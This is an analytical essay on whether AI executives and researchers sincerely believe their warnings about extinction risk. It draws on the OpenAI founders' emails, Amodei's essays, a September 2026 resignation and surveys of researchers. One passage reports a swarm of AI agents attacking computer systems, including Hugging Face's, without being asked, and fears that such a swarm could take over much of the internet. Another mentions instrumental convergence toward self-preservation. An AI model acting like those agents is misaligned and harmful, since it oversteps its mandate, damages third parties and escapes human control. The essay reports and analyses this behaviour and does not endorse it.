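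In a 2023 interview, Amodei gave his best-known estimate, a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". He added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine". His reasons for building AI are more personal than the others', and include a belief that delay would also lead to deaths. He trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

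Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns about AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might be only one or two years away. He listed AI companies among the dangers, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one, Axios reported. But he also criticised "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about it, and he thought humanity's odds were good. He wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for building it was simple and authoritarian countries would carry on, but eight months later he called for slowing it.

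### The missing mood

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private, and what they actually expect to happen to them, and write that these can often differ. An executive whose public words differ from his private thoughts is exaggerating or playing down the danger, while one whose private thoughts differ from what he expects has a divided belief.

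They suspect that many AI leaders understood the arguments for catastrophe but never absorbed them. In 2015 nobody had seen ChatGPT, and the leaders' families and neighbours weren't worried about AI. The end of the world was an exciting story, "too huge to properly grasp", and telling it could bring attention, as well as tens of millions of dollars from funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely. The leaders probably didn't picture their own mistake killing everyone they knew; they didn't believe in the danger the way people believe in looking for traffic before crossing the road.

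The evidence for this is what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a *missing mood*, the absence of a feeling that anyone who really held a belief would have. Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief, horror or "desperate drive to do something about it" in Altman's remark about great companies. Yudkowsky had similarly observed in 2006 that people who would be horrified if a doctor told them their child had cancer could discuss human extinction with perfect calm, although it would include that child's death. He thought people react more to the description of an event than to the event itself.

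They read Altman's remark itself differently. They guess that people who talk this way worry that some of their friends would think them foolish for dismissing the danger entirely. Saying that AI will end the world makes them sound visionary, and joking about it shows that they aren't rattled. Someone who speaks for those reasons may never have sincerely judged, even in private, that the world will end, so his expectations may not conflict with any belief he sincerely professes. He is more like the believer Neil Van Leeuwen describes, whose creed shows which group he belongs to.

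### Habit, optimism and who becomes a founder

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer several explanations simpler than divided belief. One is that the field has become used to terrible odds. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit, and AI researchers discuss such figures casually at work. Anaesthetists once made a similar mistake. For more than two decades, their patients died at over a hundred times the later rate. They had studied the problem thoroughly, but thought they were doing well because they compared themselves with surgeons.

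Another explanation is that the leaders are optimistic and believe their own estimates of the risk, even though these are too low. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses detailed letters from worried engineers, and puts the chance of any setback at 20 percent "at worst". They think people give figures like that when they can't deny the risk but don't want to alarm anybody.

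They also think that founding an AI company selects for people who can convince themselves that things will be all right. They told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish, and they advised Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. People who expected the problem to be as hard as launching a rocket didn't found OpenAI. Founders selected this way need not have changed their minds after starting a company. Similarly, some Livermore designers may already have been calm about the bomb when the laboratory hired them.

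They go further and write that the people who "genuinely understood superintelligence" didn't start AI companies. If starting one proves that a person didn't understand, no founder could count against the claim. Amodei worked on AI's risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and came to a different conclusion about what to do. He may be wrong, but founding a company doesn't by itself show that he failed to understand the danger.

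Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, starts by ruling out ignorance, since the leaders have talked about the risk so often. He then suggests four reasons why they carry on:

- Someone else will build it if they don't.
- People within a company believe that humanity needs their company to get there first.
- The company has a macho culture of "we can handle it".
- Markets and the company's own short-term interests reward going ahead.

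People often treat the first two beliefs as one, but they justify different things. If someone else will build the same AI anyway, an executive's choice makes no difference, and he may as well take the money and the interesting work. Musk's line about being a participant is an example of this reasoning. The second belief, which Amodei relies on, is that the executive's own company would do it better, so his choice matters a great deal. This is harder to justify, because four companies can't all be the most careful. But every company except the worst could be right that some rival is worse.

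Häggström thinks all four reasons contribute, and stresses that explaining the behaviour doesn't excuse it. None of the four requires compartmentalization. The culture of "we can handle it" would probably involve motivated reasoning, and an executive could respond to market incentives while fully aware of the danger.

A few people in the field can accept the full risk of AI and build it without conflict or dread, because they don't think human extinction would be so bad. According to several accounts, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life.

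### How much calm can show

People can be calm about a danger they believe is real. A surgeon may tell a patient that one in ten people die during an operation, then sleep well and operate the next morning. Soldiers joke before an attack. Carol Cohn lost much of her fear of nuclear war while she still thought nuclear strategy was destructive. Chief executives also get a lot of practice at sounding calm in public.

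An executive's calm on stage can be strong evidence that his belief is divided only if calm is rare among people who mean what they say, and the example of surgeons suggests that it is common. To illustrate with invented figures, if 90 percent of executives with divided beliefs would sound calm, and so would 80 percent of those who fully believe their warnings, then calm tells us little. If we thought the two equally likely before an executive spoke, his calm should raise our estimate that his belief is divided from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

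The surgeon is calm, but he also takes precautions. He checks the blood type, counts the instruments and gets the patient's consent. If he did none of this, we would doubt that he took the one-in-ten risk seriously, however gravely he spoke. The strongest part of the missing-mood argument is therefore about conduct, namely the missing drive to do something.

Shortly before his remark about great companies, Altman had proposed to Musk that they start a laboratory, arguing that AI was coming anyway. Whether that counts as responding to the threat or adding to it depends on whether the replacement argument is sound and whether he believed it.

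One private letter does express fear about AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". If DeepMind won, he wrote, that would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had no public to impress, but he was afraid of who would control AI, not that the machines would kill everyone. He was also writing to approve higher salaries so that OpenAI could beat DeepMind.

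### When the founders began to cite rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a common justification for building AI appeared years after the decision to build it. When parents ask engineers at AI companies why they are doing this, the engineers reply that otherwise China will do it first, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". The delay makes this reason look like a rationalization.

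*OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* combines emails from the court file with others that OpenAI published. On 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

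The replacement argument is older than OpenAI, and only the version about China came later. In the published emails, China came up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported Musk's view that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, so China was an extra argument for a change Musk was already considering. Musk was also worried about theft, which is as much a reason to improve security as to build faster.

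| Date | Who made the argument | Who might build or control AI otherwise | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | Start a nonprofit laboratory |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Pay whatever it takes to hire the best researchers |
| July 2017 | Musk | China, by taking OpenAI's work | Change course |
| Mid-2025 | Musk | Others, whom he didn't name | Take part instead of watching |
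| November 2026 | Amodei | Authoritarian states | Keep building, but more slowly |

The argument's early date doesn't prove that it motivated Altman. He was writing to Musk, who was very rich and already afraid of Google. Musk later said that OpenAI existed because Page hadn't taken AI safety seriously enough. Altman may have believed what he wrote and also known that it would appeal to Musk. In the email, he gives two short sentences to whether anyone can stop AI, then discusses building it before Google does and setting up a laboratory.

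The changing rivals also make the removal test hard to apply. The scientists at Los Alamos had named one enemy, and it surrendered. If OpenAI's reason was to keep Google from being first, that reason lost much of its force once ChatGPT had put OpenAI ahead, but by then there were other competitors to cite, some of which existed because of the same argument. Häggström recounts that distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each set of founders may have been right about the company they distrusted, but together they created a race in which it seems pointless for any of them to stop.

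### Money and control in the letters

OpenAI's founders wrote far more precisely about the odds of winning than about the odds of catastrophe. In 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably exceed 10 percent within two or three years. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he put the company's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically. The published emails contain no comparable figure for the chance of disaster, although the court copies have many redactions.

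Altman and Musk discussed safeguards against dangerous technology in private messages. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that could compromise humanity's safety. The Verge describes a trial exhibit in which Musk replied to the idea of a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He said governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The two men would have had little reason to write these messages if they had thought the danger was only a slogan.

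OpenAI's public message about openness was less candid. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is left out of the court copies, told Musk that giving AI away freely might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered within an hour. He agreed that the company should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, but wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The founders had been presenting openness as a way to keep AI safe, so they were exaggerating a reassurance, not the dangers that critics accuse them of exaggerating as marketing.

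In 2017 OpenAI's founders negotiated over turning it into a for-profit company, and they spent much of that summer on shares, board seats and who would be chief executive. Brockman described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on holding 50 to 60 percent of the equity. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They feared that Musk would end up with absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also wrote that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their own decisions, and had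 not pressed the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. They added that "because it seemed so hubristic, we have not been seriously considering the implications of ..."

In the letters, Sutskever and Brockman came closest to confessing divided belief when they compared themselves to experts who ignore AI safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Ten weeks earlier, Sutskever had written that in as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He professed to believe that OpenAI might soon build the most powerful technology in history, but he negotiated as if he were joining an ordinary start-up.

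The division concerned success and the danger of a dictatorship, and the email doesn't show what either of them expected about extinction. Andy Egan's friend, who tried to check email during a power cut, had the same innocent kind of fragmented belief, which a reminder can fix. The two of them also corrected their division when they noticed it, though Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the plan for a for-profit company collapsed. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

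The idea that OpenAI might be doing harm also came up, but it didn't lead anyone to propose stopping. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher working for Musk at Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, "you might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy everything. The most promising solution he could think of was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk forwarded this, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

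The founders' optimism is easier to document. In the same week, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Eight years later, Amodei was asking for more time because nobody had solved it. Sutskever had also predicted in July 2017 that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. Since the founders were overconfident about robotics as well as safety, their optimism was probably partly temperament, though people raising money also have a reason to be optimistic about both.

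OpenAI published its own selection of letters from the lawsuit to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. It quotes him suggesting in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would "probably" be better. But The Verge describes another email from that month in which he suggested an independent, "pure play" nonprofit. He seems to have held both views within a few weeks, and a reader who saw only one side's selection would get the wrong idea of him.

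### Amodei's defence of building

Amodei has given the most complete version of the considered gamble. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On his account, a careful company can lower the risk from its own models and also from everyone else's, by giving competitors something to copy.

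Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

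If he is right about the balance, his warnings and his conduct are consistent. As in the earlier example of the founder who compares 25 percent with 24 or 27, the relevant comparison is with the risk without Anthropic. The comparison with bridge engineers is also somewhat weaker. An engineer who refuses to build a dangerous bridge usually leaves people with no bridge, which is safe. If someone else were certain to build a worse one in the same place and make everyone cross it, a bridge with a 10 percent chance of collapse might be the safest option available. But the recruits are evidence only that rivals are interested in Anthropic's practices. They don't show how much safer the rivals become, or whether the added safety makes up for the acceleration.

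Amodei's change of mind during 2026 counts in his favour. He said he changed it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. His belief responded to events, as a factual belief should by the test Neil Levy's work suggests. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him within hours (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted all four of the largest laboratories as endorsing a slower pace.

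Amodei still says that a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but he says in the same essay that slowing down would also give society time to decide how it wants to use AI. Legislators didn't need a more powerful model to start on that in 2023.

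He has also written that stopping AI is undesirable partly because he thinks it can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He has set himself a removal test, but the trigger is his own belief, and he names no event or probability that would change it. His father's death, his company and twelve years of work give him reasons to keep that belief. Those could be good reasons for taking a risk and still bias his judgment of how large it is.

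The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a chance of extinction of up to 2 percent for the benefits of AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström points out that such a limit can't apply to each new model separately, because 35 releases that each carried a 2 percent chance of ending the world would bring the total to about 51 percent. Amodei's range is far above Aaronson's limit, so unless he would accept a much higher risk than Aaronson for the same benefits, he needs the argument that stopping would be worse.

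### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think AI executives exaggerate their warnings to appeal to investors. Serazio, who studies media, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that if investors believe AI can wipe out civilization, they will also believe it can handle office email. Quartz described Amodei as delivering his January warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

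Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks speculating about what the executives believe is a waste of time. She argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, whatever the executives believe. She finds it suspicious that the September warnings came just as people of different politics were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Her objection that the warnings distract could be right even if every warning were sincere, so it isn't evidence of exaggeration.

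Obsolete replies that if frightening people were good for business, more technology companies would do it. When the article came out, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who said explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company had gained most from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2014 he had invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. So at least one executive with a great deal of money at stake expected warnings to hurt his interests.

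Facebook, however, was already rich and had a business to protect. A new laboratory needs donors and gifted staff, and warnings might help it attract them. This version of the marketing theory predicts that founders will tone down their warnings as their companies grow. Altman did so, and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to shake off his reputation as a doomer. Obsolete attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the two men may have changed their minds. The theory would also predict silence from them in 2026, when their companies were worth far more. Instead, both called for the industry to slow down, and Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during this spell of warnings. A critic can answer that trillion-dollar companies need frightening products again. But the theory would then explain warnings from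 small companies, reassurance from growing ones and warnings from giants, and it is hard to see what it would rule out.

Warnings also invite regulation. In his first email to Musk, Altman promised that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". In 2024, OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. This supports the view that warnings work against a company's interests, since OpenAI ended up fighting the kind of law that warnings encourage. It also gives the critics better evidence than Altman's tone of voice. A person can fear extinction and still think a particular bill is badly written, but a company that warns of catastrophe and resists binding rules is asking the public to trust its judgment.

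The private record doesn't suggest that AI executives invented their fear for the public. Altman and Musk were writing to each other about the danger of AI before they had an AI product to sell. An employee at one of the leading companies reported discussing the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and told Obsolete that the concern was "usually" quite genuine.

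## AI company staff: what they say in private and what they give up

Employees of AI companies hear what their executives say in private. In September 2026, one employee resigned and publicly described what he had heard, and colleagues still at the company supported his account.

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). A similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views.

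### Who said what

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop*, he said there sometimes seemed to be "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead.

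Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said he was speaking only for himself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

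These claims rest on different kinds of authority:

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people express more fear in private than in the press | Coxon | Conversations he heard, with nobody named |
| Fear of rivals may be excessive | Coxon | His impression of the mood |
| Extinction is more than 10 percent likely within a decade | Hubinger | His personal estimate |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | His job, which is to lead that research |
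| More senior staff are generally more concerned | Marks | His impression of colleagues, without figures |

Hubinger is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, but his job gives him much less authority on the chance of extinction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that his figure is a personal estimate, not a company forecast. The estimate isn't unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

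### What Coxon gave up

A *costly signal* is an act so expensive that someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to do it. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their promised shares. Coxon told Axios that he left after four, so he gave up all of his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, when they presumably owned their shares.

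He must have cared a good deal about something other than the money to leave two months early, because fear of dying doesn't explain why he didn't wait. Suppose the shares were worth $500,000 (an invented figure, since Axios gave no value). A person who sees a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade has at least a 90 percent chance of living to spend the money, so the shares should still be worth about $450,000 to him. He may have thought it wrong to go on helping, or wanted to speak before Anthropic's stock market listing. He may also have wanted people to believe him, and giving up the shares would have made him more credible, as his own remark suggests.

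Someone who only wanted fame might also have given up the shares. paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, so Coxon had prepared for a large audience. But people with a sincere warning also want an audience, and he gave up more than the shares. According to The Next Web, he was leaving the industry altogether, and several years of an AI researcher's salary could easily be worth more than one unvested grant.

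How much Coxon gave up depends partly on when he started. paddo cites a report that he joined Anthropic in July 2026, and critics who say he stayed only six weeks. If he joined in July, he had worked there for ten weeks at most and would have had to wait almost four more months for his shares. Many people who dislike a new job leave within four months, but few would leave if a large payment were two months away.

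He also still holds shares in OpenAI. His posts could have raised their value if frightening claims make AI companies look powerful, or lowered it if warnings bring regulation, especially as he suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. So he no longer had a motive to promote Anthropic, but he still had a financial interest in how people reacted to his posts.

On balance, Coxon's departure is good evidence that he believes his own warning, but it doesn't make him a better witness to what executives feel.

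### Fear in private

Coxon reported that AI leaders are more alarmed in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if they were exaggerating for effect. Sam Altman did not mention extinction when he testified to Congress, which would fit Coxon's description.

Coxon's report is hearsay, though. He named and quoted nobody, and as a pretraining researcher a few months into his job, he may not have heard much from Anthropic's executives. Journalists at Axios offer some independent support. They wrote that they had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". But those people were talking to reporters, so their remarks weren't private in the sense Coxon meant.

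Jasmine Sun, a writer who reports on the culture of AI researchers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an executive who doesn't care much about safety might pretend to care a lot, because many of the best researchers care about it and the company needs to hire them. So an executive who confides his fears to a young researcher may be sincere, or may be trying to persuade that researcher to stay.

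Hubinger's statement is harder to explain as salesmanship. A company might benefit from telling investors that its product is powerful enough to kill everyone, but hardly from telling them, weeks before it sells them shares, that it has no plan for controlling such a product. Anthropic's official statement, according to paddo, was about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Hubinger's candour could still help to recruit safety researchers, who may prefer an honest employer, but that would reward him for stating his beliefs truthfully, not for overstating them.

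Private fear would also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the missing mood, which rests largely on the leaders' public statements. Leaders who are frightened in private may only appear calm in public.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". They may have divided beliefs, if they would name a high risk when asked, or they may never have thought hard about it. He thought the stakes were "well-understood" at Anthropic, but that staff were caught in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Anthropic, which he resigned from, describes its own considered gamble the same way.

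### Why senior staff might worry more

Marks says that senior staff are the most worried, which does not fit the simplest version of motivated reasoning, in which people with more to lose from a frightening conclusion are less likely to reach it. Senior staff generally have more shares, status and years invested in the work, so under that version they should be the least worried.

Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose a company's early employees joined because they feared AI, and on average put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, while later employees joined once it was famous and successful, and put the risk at 10 percent. If wealth then biased the early employees and lowered their average to 17 percent, senior staff would still be more worried than junior staff, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the bias. Promotion could widen the gap if a company founded on fear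 of AI favours people who share that fear, much as Hugh DeWitt thought Livermore favoured hawks.

Senior staff may also know more, because they see results from unreleased models and hear about incidents that their juniors don't. They have good reason to worry if the news is bad.

Marks's observation therefore counts against a strong bias towards low estimates of the risk, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. It also doesn't show whether people's reasons for continuing to build AI are biased. An executive who thinks his company is more careful than its rivals has more reason to keep building if he believes AI is extremely dangerous, so he can be very worried about AI and still reach the conclusion that suits him.

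### Paranoia about rivals

Such a bias might enter through what Coxon calls "excessive paranoia". According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If staff overestimate how reckless OpenAI or China would be without Anthropic in the race, they could be right about the danger of AI and still be wrong to build it. The founder in the earlier example made this mistake.

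Coxon's view is unusually useful because he had worked at OpenAI, one of the feared rivals, and could compare Anthropic's picture of it with what he had seen there. But he hedged the remark heavily, with "sometimes", "feels like" and "maybe". He also thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in the stakes, which partly supports the fear he calls excessive. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to lead to that.

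Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger is extreme, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. According to The Next Web, they judged the same reasoning differently, and only Hubinger found it good enough to keep working under. They may also disagree partly about whether the race can be changed. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the moment "to call for different conditions". Someone who thinks employees can change the race has less reason to accept the replacement argument than someone who thinks they can only join it or watch.

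The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the commercial part of Marks's explanation. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools. Newport thinks the companies could drop these agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. He guesses that they keep building them because of an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He gives no revenue figures and admits that he isn't certain of the motive. On his account the staff are sincere, but they hold their belief more as a creed than as a forecast, so it would probably survive evidence that ought to change it.

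### Jasmine Sun's interviews

Sun, who lives in San Francisco, has questioned many of these people directly. She calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", though she describes it as a personal project rather than a formal study like Hugh Gusterson's at Livermore. She told 80,000 Hours that she would sit down for an hour with a researcher from a leading AI company, whether a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, and talk off the record about AI's effects on the world and how hopeful the researcher was.

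Sun asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left for someone like that. Sun also found that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everybody was "not an uncommon belief". She said that if she believed this, she probably wouldn't build the technology, so she asked the researchers why they were building it and whether it felt dissonant.

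She recounts that they mostly gave reasons rather than describing a feeling. The most common reason was that success would bring a far better world, with cures for all diseases, cheap goods and freedom from work people dislike. Many had considered the risk and were willing to take it, though other people would carry most of it.

Sun found another common answer more disturbing. Many people in AI think that somebody is bound to build superintelligence, so their own refusal would change nothing. A researcher could then say that his involvement might at least make the technology safer, and add "might as well get my bag", meaning his share of the money. As with the executives, the claim that he makes AI safer conflicts with the claim that his choice changes nothing.

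The wish for a share of the money came partly from fear. People in Silicon Valley joke that anyone who doesn't own part of an AI company before machines take over the work will fall into a "permanent underclass". When the interviewer suggested this was posturing, Sun agreed that few people believe it literally, but said it was changing what they did. A friend of hers doing a doctorate at Berkeley said half her cohort had decided to graduate early to get jobs at AI companies.

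When students cut short their doctorates to obtain shares in an AI company, it is some evidence that they expect AI to soon make other careers worth less, although high pay would tempt them anyway. The same people act on their forecast of unemployment but not on their forecast of extinction. This is not necessarily a sign of a divided mind, because someone who fully believed both forecasts would do the same if he cared mainly about himself. Shares would protect him from unemployment, but nothing he could buy would protect him from extinction.

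Sun also met a few influential people who didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One, referring to humans as monkeys, said he was more worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show". Sun thought such views were rare inside the companies.

Asking people whether their work feels dissonant is a poor way to detect dissonance, because someone who has found a satisfying justification should report no discomfort, just like someone who never felt any. Sun didn't say how many interviews she did or how many people gave each answer, and nobody else can check the interviews because they were off the record. They are better evidence of which reasons researchers give than of which reasons motivate them.

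### Differences by employer and role

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who saw little to worry about were largely academics.

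All the company researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself, and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries "on their own". Academics described the reverse. One said that a person who brought up such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Unlike Gusterson's weapons designers, the company staff don't have to think about the dangers of their work alone, so if they compartmentalize, they don't do it by staying silent. But a belief people constantly discuss can still have no effect on a decision, as with the engineer's pension plan.

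Participants offered competing explanations for the gap between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had seen AI improve first-hand while sceptics' predictions failed. Some said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which is another selection effect. The more sceptical participants said that companies answer to investors and so have reason to overstate what their systems will do.

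An earlier survey gives a different impression of industry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
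| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if commercial interests lower people's estimates of risk. But at most 18 of the respondents worked in industry, and a gap of 0.3 between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. "Industry" also covered anyone building machine learning systems for a company, so the result is weak evidence about staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

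The safety researchers' disagreement is far too large to be chance, even though there were only about ten of them. Most had taken part in the same AI safety fellowship. They had chosen the field because the risk worried them, and they would have less work if the risk went away. The survey can't show whether they disagree because of these influences or because they understand the subject better.

Field found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. This could be because learning about the risks makes people worry, or because worried people read more about them. Respondents also read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings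 about technology and an ordinary news story, and their opinions hardly changed. That is some evidence for the second explanation, though five minutes of reading can't show much about the effect of years working at an AI company.

### Who answers and who stays

People choose whether to take part in studies like these, which can skew the results. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks. They would have got the same result if only half of the 182 held that view but those people were four times as likely as the rest to agree to talk. The researchers looked for people who disagreed with one another, but they say they can't make definitive claims about a consensus.

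The public statements from September have a similar weakness. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies to Coxon a preference cascade, meaning that people revealed what they had long believed once others had gone first. Lichtenberg describes another kind, in which people copy a view because it already seems popular, which makes agreement look wider than it is. An Anthropic employee who thought Hubinger's 10 percent figure was absurd also had little to gain by saying so in front of 100 million readers.

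Employees who sign their names may also choose their words with their employer in mind. When Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for its models, joined the company in November 2025, he published his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He was open about this, and the company may not have asked for any changes, but readers can't know what he would have written privately.

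People who leave differ from people who stay, and each group has reasons to describe the other unfairly. Coxon, like Joseph Rotblat after Los Alamos, has to explain why colleagues who shared his fears stayed, and bias is a natural explanation for someone who has just left. Most of those who stay have accepted some reason for staying, so asking them whether the work is justified will skew the answers toward yes.

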